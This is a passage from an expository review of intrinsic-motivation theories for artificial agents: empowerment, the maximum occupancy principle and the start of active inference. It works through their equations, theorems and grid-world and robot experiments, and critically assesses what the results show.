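An agent that can alter its world can raise its empowerment without moving elsewhere. Salge and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. They gave the same motive to agents with different bodies, and the agents produced visibly different structures. In a second experiment, an agent in a hazardous world first secured its own survival and then made more of the world accessible. The researchers estimated empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, so repeated runs could differ. In a third experiment, agents adapted to the same surroundings in different ways.

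Whether an agent rebuilds its surroundings also depends on what it can sense. Suppose an agent with a horizon of two steps is at the blocked end of a long corridor. It can step left or right, stay put, or dig, which permanently removes the block on its left and opens up more corridor. If it senses only its position, it can reach four positions while the block is there and five once the block is gone. Digging raises its empowerment from 2 to 2.32 bits, so it digs. If it can also sense the block, it can bring about six distinguishable outcomes while the block is there (2.58 bits), because "block removed" and "block still there" count separately. Only five outcomes remain once the block is gone, so this agent stays beside the block and never digs.

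The same drive can thus lead an agent to open up its world or to leave it untouched. Salge and colleagues see it as a strength of the theory that the structures an agent leaves reflect its body, just as stairs and doors reflect the shape of the people who built them. But this also means that a modeller who chooses the agent's body and sensors strongly influences what it will build.

### Are empowered states good places to start from?

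If an agent doesn't yet know what it will have to do, it seems sensible to stay in a state with many options. In their 2013 introduction, Salge, Glackin and Polani developed this intuition into the hypothesis that empowerment gives an agent a task-independent motive whose effects help with a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues split the hypothesis into two mathematical questions: whether empowered states are central, and whether being in one helps with a later task.

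Their theorem on centrality concerns the set P(s₀) of all distributions over future states that the agent can produce from s₀ by choosing different policies:

E(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p‖q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is the score used in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The right-hand side is the distance from q to the furthest future the agent could bring about, with q chosen to make that distance as small as possible. Empowerment is therefore the radius of the set of reachable futures, with q at its centre. Every skill in the agent's best set lies at exactly this distance from q, as in the earlier ledge example, where staying and jumping both score 0.322 bits when the algorithm converges.

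The theorem holds for noisy and continuous worlds, where counting reachable states doesn't work. However, it follows from a standard result about channel capacity, so it is another description of empowerment and makes no separate prediction about which places score highly. Ji and colleagues illustrate "central" with small grids. In an open room of 25 squares, the agent goes to the middle. In another grid, parts of the room are closed to an agent without a key, and the key is at the top of a hallway. An agent that starts at the bottom fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room. It isn't told to use tools, but it can reach more futures from the middle with the key than without it.

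Doorways can also have high empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove that in a discrete world, empowerment equals the average logarithm of the factor by which committing to a skill reduces the number of attempts an agent needs to hit a future state. On the two-step grid, an agent that picks one of 13 reliable destinations at random needs an average of 13 attempts to hit a particular cell, but only one if it commits to the right skill. The base-2 logarithm of 13 is 3.70, so the starting cell's empowerment is 3.70 bits. In a doorway, the choice between going left and going right greatly affects how soon the agent reaches any given place, so the reduction is large.

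The second theorem concerns later tasks. Suppose the agent already has a set of skills, and then learns how much reward each state carries and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Let J be the reward it gets in this way, averaged over many possible tasks. Then

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the mutual information between skills and future states, in nats. The denominator is about 2, so each nat of effective empowerment guarantees at least half a unit of reward. The theorem requires a finite number of states. It also requires the tasks to treat all states alike: each state's reward comes independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, whose variance Ji and colleagues scale to the number of states.

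The guarantee can be weak. An agent that can reliably reach any of 13 destinations, in a world where only those destinations count, has 2.56 nats of empowerment. The theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 1.3, but the true average is about 6.0. A state with more empowerment can also have a lower average reward. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which two skills always reach their own targets with one from which three skills each reach their own target 77 per cent of the time and otherwise land on one of the other two. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.57 bits, but the average reward is 0.80 for the first and 0.95 for the second, because the third option raises the average by more than the imperfect reliability lowers it.

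The second state's advantage in that example depends on the scaling, which makes rewards more variable in the world with three targets than in the world with two. If the variances were equal, the first state would be slightly better. But if the three skills hit their own targets 80 per cent of the time, the second state is better even with equal variances, and it still has only 0.66 bits of empowerment. An agent that goes wherever empowerment is highest can therefore pass over a better place to wait.

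The guarantee fails in continuous worlds. An agent could have 1,000 skills, each of which reliably takes it to a different target, with all the targets within a centimetre of a single point. The final position reveals which skill the agent used, so the skills carry almost 10 bits of information. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the targets differ in value by at most 0.02 units. Adding more targets in the same space raises empowerment without limit but doesn't change that maximum difference. Noise would limit the number of bits, since a sensor with a resolution of a centimetre couldn't distinguish these targets. However, Ji and colleagues prove no guarantee for that case, and the modeller would be choosing the noise level.

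The guarantee can also fail in a discrete world if tasks don't treat all states alike. If every destination gives the same reward and only the size of that reward is uncertain, a choice of 1,000 destinations is worth no more than a single one, however many bits it represents. Real tasks usually favour some states over others, such as those where an animal can find food, so this condition is the one most likely to fail outside mathematics. Ji and colleagues call their results a "partial answer" to the 2013 hypothesis. Empowerment is a reasonable way to prepare for an unknown task when any state might matter, but an agent that knows something about which states are likely to matter needs to use that knowledge as well.

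### Combining control with a set goal

Catenacci Volpi and Polani include such knowledge by restricting the channel. Their goal-directed empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions could carry if it used only mixtures of action sequences that are good enough, on average, for reaching a given goal. To compute it, they change the step of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that updates each sequence's probability, adding the sequence's value for the goal, multiplied by a weight μ, to its score. The result is ordinary empowerment when μ is zero, but as μ becomes very large, only the best sequences for reaching the goal keep any probability.

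The experiment used a nine-by-nine grid with walls and a goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise carries the agent to one side, and each step adds a penalty of one unit until the agent reaches the goal. With μ = 0 and a horizon of two steps, the agent has an average empowerment of 1.93 bits, and the corresponding mixture of actions incurs a penalty 1.78 units higher than the best route would. As μ rises, both numbers fall towards zero. At μ = 0.25, the agent always reaches the goal but passes through squares with high empowerment where it can. The curve between the two extremes shows how much control the agent gives up for each improvement in its progress. Most of the loss of control occurs close to the goal, where fewer routes are still good enough.

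When μ is low, the agent may never reach the goal. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal goes through a narrow tunnel, and the route around it is much longer. With μ at 0.03, the agent stops at the tunnel entrance. At 0.04 it stops one square inside, and at 0.17 it goes through and reaches the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stop as caution, because the agent waits where it could still respond if the goal changed.

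The agent probably stops partly because of how Catenacci Volpi and Polani compute its policy. It rates its next move using values calculated on the assumption that it will later take the best route to the goal. At the following step it repeats the calculation and stays put again, so it never takes that route. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tried recomputing the values from the agent's actual policy, but the results oscillated and never settled.

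Chung and colleagues instead combine control and a goal by adding the two scores. In their pendulum experiments, the task reward is 1 for each simulated step near upright and 0 otherwise. With only this reward, the controller never succeeded, because none of the plans it sampled from the hanging position reached upright, so they all scored zero. With empowerment added, the single pendulum was upright for 78 to 100 per cent of the time and the pole on the cart for 60 to 100 per cent. On both systems, every search method did better with the combined score than with empowerment alone. The double pendulum was upright for 86 per cent of the time with one search method, 46 per cent with another and 0 per cent with the remaining two.

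The combination seems to work because empowerment is given so little weight. Chung and colleagues multiply it by 0.0001, so the task reward for a single step near upright outweighs thousands of nats of empowerment. Empowerment therefore decides between plans only while none of them earns any task reward. It guides the search towards upright, and then the task reward keeps the pendulum there. This depends on the goal happening to be the most controllable state. If the task were to hold the pendulum at a less controllable angle, empowerment might guide the search in the wrong direction.

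### Learning in larger worlds

In all these experiments, the modeller gives the agent the rules of its world or a simulator that follows them. Ji and colleagues, in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, test agents that must learn from experience in much larger worlds. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains the skill policy and the empowerment-seeking policy described earlier. In each episode, the agent first follows the empowerment-seeking policy, then picks a skill at random and carries it out from the state it has reached.

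| World | Outcomes counted | What SEE's empowerment-seeking agent does | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in an arena | All 42 variables, including joint angles | Walks to the middle and stays | Barely move |
| The same robot with a ball | Position of the ball | Walks up to the ball | Don't reliably get close to the ball |
| Gripper with three cubes | Positions of the cubes | Moves behind the cubes and stays | Disturb the cubes but don't stay near them |
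| Craftax-Classic, a survival game | Contents of the inventory | Unlocks 7 to 8 of 22 achievements, including those from the skill phase | About 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method |

In the robot worlds, the earlier methods are Mohamed and Rezende's and LatentGCE, a 2021 method that learns a linear Gaussian channel. Neither has complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. In a simple pendulum test, their version of LatentGCE correctly identified the upright position as the most empowered state, but their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method didn't. The comparison is therefore more informative about LatentGCE than about the older method, which was unstable throughout.

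The survival game is the hardest test. The agent receives 1,345 numbers at each step and chooses among 17 actions. It gathers wood, builds a crafting table and makes tools without being rewarded for it. In selected episodes, it surrounds itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies are nearby. Ji and colleagues describe this as building a house, but they don't report how often it happens.

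The score of 7 to 8 achievements needs qualification. Many achievements consist of collecting or making things, which an agent that seeks control over its inventory already tends to do. The 5.5 figure comes from an earlier publication. Ji and colleagues describe the amount of training as the same, but SEE takes an extra 0.9 simulator steps for every step they count.

A more serious problem is that achievements and empowerment don't rise together across versions of the method. SEE gradually introduces a correction during training, and without it the skill values no longer estimate a lower bound on empowerment. When Ji and colleagues left the correction out, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, the highest number they report. When they applied it from the start, the agent unlocked far fewer than with the gradual schedule. So the experiments show that a method built around empowerment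 can learn elaborate behaviour in a large world, but not that more empowerment produced it, because the variety of skills the agent tries out may account for much of the result.

### Settling down, looking too far and moving the wrong thing

An agent that seeks control has no reason to leave the most controllable state within reach once it has found it. On Klyubin and colleagues' grid, empowerment is highest near a box that the agent can push and see. The agent will therefore go to the box and stay there. It need not push the box, because empowerment measures what the agent could do. Critics who want an account of exploration or play can fairly object that this agent gets stuck at the first highly controllable object it finds.

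The large experiments don't resolve the objection. Ji and colleagues count it as a success when the robot goes to the ball or the gripper stays behind the cubes, and maximising empowerment explains both behaviours. But the kicking and pushing come from the skill policy, after the agent has picked a skill at random, so seeking control doesn't explain what the robot does with the ball.

Controllable things can also be trivial. A robot that senses all its joint angles can send a lot of information by twitching. Ji and colleagues found this problem in one version of their method when they counted all 42 variables. The estimated information was high, but the robot did nothing interesting. They reduced the problem by adding noise to the states from which the method identifies skills, so that tiny movements didn't count. In other environments, they left out most of the variables. Both remedies work,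 but both require the designers to decide what is worth controlling.

The planning horizon can be too short or too long. An agent that looks five steps ahead gives no weight to a seed that takes ten steps to sprout, or to a poison that takes ten steps to act. Ji and colleagues show a milder effect on two grids, each with two halves joined by a doorway, which is central in one grid and in a corner in the other. With a discount factor of 0.5, the central doorway scores highly, but in the other grid the high scores are in the middle of each half. With a factor of 0.95, which gives later steps more weight, the high scores are at the doorway in both grids. However, Chung and colleagues report that their controller is highly sensitive to the planning horizon and that lengthening it can make performance worse. In complex worlds, their controller also needs many more simulated plans than one with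 a well-designed task reward.

### Sharing a world with other agents

Other agents change how much control is available in a place. Suppose an agent is alone and can either stay where it is or go through a doorway. Both actions always work, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If a second agent blocks the doorway at random half the time, going through succeeds only half the time, like the jump onto the ledge, and the first agent's empowerment falls to 0.32 bits. If the first agent can see whether the doorway is free before it chooses, it has 1 bit when the doorway is free and none when it is blocked, an average of 0.5 bits. An unpredictable neighbour adds noise to the results of an agent's actions, so an agent that seeks control does better to avoid the neighbour or watch it before acting.

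A predictable neighbour can have the opposite effect. If the second agent reliably moves aside or follows when the first one approaches, the first can move it around like the box on the grid. Salge and colleagues list becoming the leader of a gang, accumulating money and staying healthy among the seemingly separate drives that empowerment was meant to unify. But an agent with this motive gives no weight to its neighbour's control, so in a narrow passage it may take the position that gives it the most options even if that leaves the neighbour with none.

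Empowerment is harder to define when both agents seek it. Although an agent's empowerment doesn't depend on its own habits, it does depend on its neighbour's, which change as the neighbour responds. The equations for a single agent don't specify whether each agent treats the other as fixed, predicts its response or shares a common measure with it, so the modeller has to decide. Different choices can lead the same two agents to compete for the doorway or to take turns. The 2026 study of empowerment in groups takes up this problem.

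## How does seeking many possible futures produce purposeful behaviour?

An agent that seeks empowerment can settle in the most controllable place it finds, but the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) rewards an agent only for variety in what actually happens. Standing still at a crossroads therefore brings no reward. The agent has to keep acting, and keep varying its actions, for as long as it can. MOP's supporters argue that eating, hiding and avoiding danger all follow from this need to keep acting.

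### How MOP scores a path

A path is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give each path the return

R = Σ γᵗ [−α ln π(aₜ|sₜ) − β ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)]

The first term is large when the agent takes an action it rarely takes in that state, and the second is large when the action leads to an unlikely next state. The weight α on actions must be positive, but the weight β on state transitions may be zero.

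Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and the agent has five actions. If it picks evenly among them, every step gives a reward of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If it takes one action nine times in ten and splits the rest evenly among the other four, the frequent action gives 0.11 nats and each of the others gives 3.69, but the average is 0.46. The agent can't keep getting the high reward for rare actions, because an action that it takes often stops being rare.

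Averaging the return over all the paths that a policy could produce gives the value of a state:

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)]

H(A|s) is the policy entropy in state s, and H(S′|s,a) is how unpredictable the next state is once the current state and action are known. The discounted sum of these terms over time is path occupancy, and a MOP agent follows the policy that maximizes it.

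"Rare" here means improbable under the agent's present policy, not seldom visited in the past. A novelty-seeking agent loses interest in a room as the room becomes familiar, but a MOP agent finds it as attractive on the thousandth visit as on the first, because the futures reachable from it haven't changed.

### Why occupancy has to be entropy

Many formulas reward variety, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only one that meets three conditions. They suppose that taking a path of probability p adds an amount C(p) to the agent's occupancy. C must fall as p rises, so that unlikely paths add more, and it must vary smoothly. The average gain from a two-step path must also equal the average gain from its first step plus the average gain from its second.

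The last demand, additivity, narrows the choice of function most. Take C(p) = 1 − p, which satisfies the other two. An agent that makes two even choices between left and right gains ½ each time, or 1 in total. But each complete path has probability ¼, so the agent gains only ¾ if the path is counted as a single step. Its score would depend on whether the modeller counted the two moves as two steps or one. With C(p) = −ln p, the total is the same either way, because ln 4 = ln 2 + ln 2. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that C(p) = −k ln p, whose average is entropy, is the only function that meets all their demands. The positive constant k sets the unit.

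Claude Shannon derived entropy in a similar way in 1948, as a measure of information. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues assume less additivity than he did, requiring it only for two-step paths, but they require more smoothness and assume from the start that occupancy is an average of gains.

The theorem doesn't determine the values of α, β or γ. It also assumes that occupancy depends only on probabilities. A step to the next square and a journey across a continent add the same amount to occupancy if they are equally probable, so "occupying space" describes MOP only loosely.

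Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, argue against theories based on mutual information because mutual information is not generally additive. The information that a whole path of actions carries about a whole path of states generally differs from the sum of the information in the two halves. They regard additivity as a form of rationality, because all moments then count equally and an agent can break a long problem into short ones. Additivity is convenient, but an agent can still plan with empowerment by calculating the empowerment of each state separately and adding up the results along its route, as Ji and colleagues' agents do.

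### The best policy is random on purpose

Additivity allows the modeller to write the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. This is the Bellman equation, the basis of most methods for solving Markov decision processes:

V(s) = α H(A|s) + Σ π(a|s) [β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. The value of being somewhere is the variety the agent produces now plus the discounted value of wherever it ends up. The policy that maximises this is

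π(a|s) = exp{[β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)] / α} / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and the best achievable value is V(s) = α ln Z(s). This kind of rule is a softmax. Each action gets a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Actions with similar scores have similar probabilities, and an action whose score falls far behind almost never happens.

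Each state's value depends on the values of other states, so the modeller starts with a guess for every state, calculates new values from the old ones, and repeats until they stop changing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure always converges, that the solution is unique and that no other policy does better. The policy depends only on the ratio of β to α. If the world is fully predictable, H(S′|s,a) is zero everywhere and β has no effect.

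Randomness is part of the best solution for a MOP agent, whereas a conventional reward-seeking agent has a single best action in each state, or a tie, and any randomness has to be added separately. Reinforcement learning researchers had long obtained the same kind of softmax by adding an entropy bonus to ordinary rewards, mainly to help agents learn. MOP uses only the entropy bonus, without the rewards.

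### A fork between life and death

So far nothing in the equations looks like a purpose. A simple fork shows where one comes from. Let α be 1 and β be 0. One branch leads to a region where the agent will always have five actions and can never die. Its best policy there is to choose evenly, which earns ln 5 at every step, so the region is worth

V = ln 5 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ln 5 / (1 − γ)

The other branch leads to death, an absorbing state where the only available action is to stay. A single action has no entropy, so V = 0. This value is an assumption, and Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that physical death is a state of high entropy. The softmax rule weights each branch by exp(γV), which is exp(0) = 1 for death, so the odds of choosing life are 5 to the power γ/(1 − γ).

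In a harsher world, the agent has five safe actions and one fatal action at every step. The same equations give the average number of choices it makes before it picks the fatal one.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the safe region | Odds of choosing life at the fork | Average choices before death in the harsher world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 nats | 1 to 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 nats | 5 to 1 | 27 |
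| 0.9 | 16.09 nats | 1,953,125 to 1 | about 9.8 million |

With no foresight, the agent walks at random and is as likely to die as to live. At γ = 0.9, only about one in nearly two million agents takes the wrong branch, so an observer would naturally say that they want to live. The objective and the rule for choosing are the same in every row, and no agent gets a reward for living. Foresight makes the choice nearly certain because small choices over a long future add up to a large difference in value, which the softmax turns into enormous odds. The modeller's choice of γ therefore determines how strongly the agent favours survival.

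Hunger affects the agent's choices in the same way. When its energy store is nearly full, almost any move leaves food within reach, so the actions have similar scores and the agent wanders. When it has 5 units left and the food is five steps away, any detour is fatal. In the four-room world, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found squares near the food where an agent with 5 units considers only one action.

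### What counts as an action?

With β at zero, MOP counts the available actions whether or not they have any effect. Suppose an agent can enter either a cell with five unconnected buttons or an open field where it can always walk in four directions. The cell is worth ln 5/(1 − γ) and the field ln 4/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the agent is about 7.5 times as likely to choose the cell. Raising β doesn't change this, because both places are fully predictable. An agent that sought empowerment would choose the field, since the buttons give it no control.

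Modellers can avoid this by choosing which actions are available in each place. In the four rooms, an agent has nine actions away from the walls and fewer beside them. If it could also push uselessly against a wall, squares beside walls would have a higher value. The choice of available actions therefore affects MOP much as the choice of sensors affects empowerment.

Even survival depends on counting actions in this way. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a variant that measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default policy, instead of measuring their entropy. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, the agent can do no better than follow it, and every state has a value of zero. Death then has the same value as life, and the odds at the fork are 1 to 1 whatever the discount factor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reject the variant because it removes the preference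 for states with many actions, and a MOP agent stays alive because of that preference.

### Visiting everywhere, or reaching many ends

In 2019, Hazan and colleagues proposed that an agent should visit all states as equally as possible, which sounds like MOP but can lead to different behaviour. Their measure, state-visitation entropy, is the entropy of the distribution of states the agent occupies over time, with later times counting for less. On a ring of 100 squares, an agent that walks clockwise for ever spends equal time on every square, so in the long run its state-visitation entropy is at the maximum, ln 100. Its path entropy, which MOP maximises, is zero because every step is predictable. An agent that flips a coin at each step to decide which of two neighbouring squares to occupy gains ln 2 of path entropy per step but never visits the other 98 squares. MOP agents often do visit many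 states, but only because varied movement tends to carry them around.

Another difference between the two measures is that the Bellman equation above doesn't apply to state-visitation entropy. Under that measure, the worth of a square depends on how often the rest of the policy brings the agent there, so no step has a fixed score.

Neither measure rewards learning as such. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes agents that can start with an action that reveals an unknown fact about how their world works, or with other actions that reveal nothing about it. In a five-state example, every best MOP policy takes the revealing action only a third of the time when both weights are set to 1 and choices depend only on the current state. In a separate three-state example, the best policy for state-visitation entropy picks an uninformative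 state at random and stays there for good. Staying put doesn't lower its score, because the measure pools all possible runs, and the agent ends up in different states in different runs. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call their agents' behaviour "curiosity-driven", but the agents in their grid worlds already know every transition probability, so they have nothing to learn about how those worlds work.

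The other related theory is that of causal entropic forces, which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer published in 2013. In their model, a force pushes a physical system towards states from which more futures are open within a fixed time horizon. Their formula covers whole paths up to that horizon, but according to Moreno-Bote and colleagues, fixing a finite horizon reduces it to the entropy of the final state.

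In the two-step grid from earlier, for example, a MOP agent that chooses evenly at each step produces 4.64 bits of path entropy, because each of the 25 sequences counts separately. Final-state entropy can't exceed 3.70 bits, because different routes to the same cell count as one result.

The cell's empowerment is also 3.70 bits, but the two measures would differ in a noisy world because empowerment leaves out the noise. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) argue that empowerment generalises earlier attempts to formalise intrinsic motivation. Kiefer reports that they vary how long the agent acts and how long it waits before looking at the result. If the agent acts only at the first step, their generalised empowerment corresponds to a "kicked" version of causal entropic forces, in which the agent gives the system one push and then lets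 it run. MOP has no fixed end point, and it counts the variety of choices along the way even if they all lead to the same place.

### Living as long, but more variously

In their main experiments, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0, so the agent maximises only the variety of its own actions. They compare it with an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive, plus a small additional reward in the four-room world. To give this reward agent some variety too, they make it take a random action with a fixed probability, chosen so that both agents live equally long on average. Differences in behaviour therefore can't simply reflect a difference in lifespan.

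Each of the four rooms has food in one corner. Over 50,000 steps, the MOP agent enters every room, and it visits every square unless food gives very little energy. The reward agent spends most of its time near one food source and doesn't usually visit the whole arena. A random walker dies before it gets far.

The next world contains a cat and a mouse. The mouse has one food source, a home that the cat can't enter and an obstacle to run around. The cat tends to move towards the mouse, with some randomness, and kills it if they meet. The MOP mouse often lures the cat into chasing it round the obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded. It runs from the cat when it has plenty of energy, but risks being caught to reach the food when it is close to starving. The reward agent also circles the obstacle, but up to 90 per cent of its circuits are clockwise, while the MOP mouse goes each way about half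 the time.

The softmax rule explains the even split. If two routes are equally good, choosing between them at random gives a MOP agent an extra ln 2, so it has a reason to keep using both. The reward agent breaks exact ties at random, so its strong preference suggests that the clockwise route was slightly better. A small advantage determines the choice of an agent that always takes the best action, but barely changes the odds for a MOP agent. Using both routes could help a real mouse, since a cat that learns would soon catch one that always ran the same way. The simulated cat doesn't learn, however, so the MOP mouse doesn't benefit from being unpredictable in this experiment.

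The third test uses a pole hinged to a moving cart. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of its track. The reward agent's only objective is to survive, so it keeps the pole close to upright, as far as possible from failure. The MOP agent needs to survive only in order to keep moving, so it swings the pole from side to side across a wide range of angles and moves the cart over most of the track, in what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing.

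The last and hardest test was a simulated four-legged robot whose continuous movements rule out an exact solution. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that normally combines rewards with an entropy bonus, and set every reward to zero. The robot "died" if its torso touched the ground or rose too high. It learned to stay on its feet and walk around, and sometimes jumped and spun. The reward agent lived about as long but made much shorter trips and spent long periods staying in the same place. When the researchers added an energy store and a source of food, the MOP robot walked straight to the food from a distance and then began to roam. The reported speeds come only from trials in which it found the food, so they don't show how reliably it finds it.

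The reward agent is a weak comparison because it acts at random with the same probability everywhere, whether in the middle of a room or next to a cat. Its planning takes these random actions into account, so it probably has to keep well away from danger, which may be why it lingers in safe places. The MOP agent can limit its random actions to moments when they do no harm. A reward agent with an entropy bonus could do the same, and in the eating experiment described at the start, such an agent behaved much like a MOP agent. The comparisons therefore show that well-placed randomness produces richer behaviour than evenly scattered randomness, but not that leaving out the reward made the difference.

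### When the world's own randomness counts

Setting β above zero rewards the agent for unpredictable events as well as for varying its own actions. In one experiment, an agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random. A lever in the corner opens and closes a fence that confines the pet but not the agent. With β at 0, the fence is open about half the time, because the agent gains nothing from the pet's movements and pressing the lever is just another action available in that corner. With β at 1, the agent leaves the fence open nearly all the time. The pet's position is part of the agent's state, so a roaming pet makes the next state less predictable. The agent therefore gives up some use of the lever to keep the fence open.

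Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. The agent gives up some of its own variety to increase the pet's, but it values the pet only as a source of unpredictability. It would gain as much from a fence that released drifting balloons, and it would gain nothing from letting the pet sleep in one place, even if the pet preferred that.

Rewarding unpredictability also draws agents towards randomness they can't control. In another version of the four rooms, every action in one room moves the agent to a random neighbouring square. This is a spatial form of the flickering-screen problem described earlier, often called the "noisy TV" problem. MOP agents spend more time in the noisy room as β rises and less as γ rises. Far-sighted agents, which have high γ, leave because they can't reliably walk to food from there and would eventually starve.

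A simplified calculation illustrates the trade-off between variety and risk. Suppose an agent always has nine actions, which earn it ln 9, or 2.20 nats, per step in a quiet room. In the noisy room, it still has nine actions, but it lands on one of eight squares at random whichever it chooses. With β = 0.3, this randomness adds 0.3 × ln 8, for a total of 2.82 nats per step. Suppose also that the noisy room carries a small, constant risk of death at each step, and compare an agent that stays there for good with one that lives safely elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, staying in the noisy room has the higher value if the chance of death per step is below about 3.2 per cent. At γ = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.29 per cent, because an agent that values its future more will accept less risk for extra variety now.

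When noise is added to the right half of the cart's track, each push there fails with some fixed probability. With β at 0, the agent avoids that half more as failures become more common. With β at 1, the time it spends there first rises with the failure rate and then falls, partly because a push is least predictable when it fails about half the time and perfectly predictable when it always fails. Seeking noise can also considerably shorten the agent's survival, depending on β and the failure rate. The walking robot behaves similarly when half its arena is noisy. It moves towards the noise as β increases, but away from it as the noise gets stronger, because it would fall over. So when β is above zero, MOP alone doesn't predict whether an agent will seek or avoid uncertainty, because that depends on β, γ and the particular dangers.

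### From simulated mice to a theory of behaviour

In a 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues turn these results into a programme for explaining behaviour in general. They arrange motivation in three layers, from top to bottom: a single permanent objective, such as occupying path space; drives, such as thirst, which come and go; and goals, such as walking to one of two nearby wells. Drinking ends the thirst and the walk, but the objective remains and will produce new drives and goals.

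The single objective is meant to stop a regress. If a goal explains an action, something else has to explain that goal, and so on. A theory with several rewards, such as food, money and company, also needs a rule for deciding which matters at a given moment, and perhaps another rule behind that. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give the example of an engineer designing a dishwashing robot, who has to weigh speed against breakages, noise and energy use. The weights may be wrong once the robot moves to a canteen without delicate glassware. MOP avoids those weights, but it still needs α, β, γ, a list of actions and a definition of death.

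The middle layer is the least developed. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that thirst, pain and fatigue evolved as warnings that an animal is approaching a state it can't leave. The simulated agents have no such signals. In the grid worlds they don't need them, because the modeller calculates the consequences of every energy level in advance. A real animal can't do that, but a feeling of thirst could replace the calculation. This is a plausible addition to MOP, but the experiments don't show how such signals would arise.

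Moreno-Bote and colleagues consider whether an infinite penalty for death could replace the absorbing state. They argue that it would produce a rigid agent that keeps as far from danger as it can, whereas MOP produces behaviour as varied as is safe. This contrast holds in a noisy world, where even a tiny chance of death makes the expected penalty infinite. In a predictable world, an agent with that penalty and no other reward would be indifferent between all the policies that never kill it, including very active ones. MOP does not make death impossible either, because the softmax gives every available action some probability, such as the far-sighted agent's one chance in about two million at the fork.

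The review defines intrinsic reward more narrowly than the 2024 paper. Its definition requires a signal that depends explicitly on the agent's policy, while the earlier one also allowed signals that depend on the transition probabilities. Taken literally, the review's definition makes the β term extrinsic, because the unpredictability of the next state, given the current state and action, does not depend on the policy. The entropy of the agent's actions counts as intrinsic under both definitions.

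Moreno-Bote and colleagues identify a paradox in MOP, the "grand roulette", in which a gambler plays roulette for ever because each spin offers a vast number of possible bets and an unpredictable result. They regard it as a caricature that may never occur in practice. Foresight makes an agent leave the noisy room only because staying there risks starvation, so a far-sighted gambler would have even more reason to stay at the wheel if the casino provided food.

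## How does active inference choose actions, and where do its goals come from?

A MOP agent gains from improbable actions and, when β is above zero, from improbable events. An active inference agent does nearly the opposite, acting to keep its observations close to what it expects. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, start from the fact that living things persist. An animal spends nearly all its time in a few of its possible bodily states, so a good model of its life would predict most of what it senses.

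The agent's generative model describes how hidden states of the world produce observations. If the model gives observation o probability P(o), its surprise is −ln P(o). An observation with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats, and one with a probability of 1 has a surprise of zero.

### Free energy as a bound on surprise

To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would have to add up the contributions of every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which is usually too much work. Variational free energy replaces surprise with a quantity that the agent can calculate from its current beliefs. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* writes it as

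F = D[Q(s)‖P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state, P(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that appeared in the discussion of empowerment. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's belief is exactly right. The agent doesn't need to know P(s|o) to use the formula, because the same quantity equals

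F = D[Q(s)‖P(s)] − average of ln P(o|s)

The first term measures how far the agent's new belief is from its prior belief P(s), and the second measures how badly the new belief explains the observation.

Suppose an animal thinks a corner is equally likely to be full of food or empty. It smells food 80 per cent of the time if the corner is full and 20 per cent of the time if it is empty. When it smells food, the surprise is 0.69 nats. If it kept its old belief, its free energy would be 0.92 nats. Raising its belief that the corner is full to 0.8 lowers free energy to 0.69 nats, the lowest value any belief can give. To lower it further, the animal has to act so that it senses something its model makes more probable.

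### From perceiving to planning

An agent evaluates a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, by predicting which observations it would produce, because the agent can't calculate the free energy of observations it hasn't made yet. Averaging over the predicted observations gives the plan's expected free energy, G. (Papers on active inference often call a plan a policy, but "plan" avoids confusion with the policies of the other theories.) The agent then treats plans with low G as more probable, usually by making each plan's probability proportional to exp(−G).

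Parr and Friston defend this step with an argument by contradiction. They assume that an agent minimises free energy and that its actions fulfil its beliefs about what it will do. If the agent didn't believe it would choose plans with low expected free energy, it would choose other plans and so wouldn't minimise free energy, which contradicts the first assumption.

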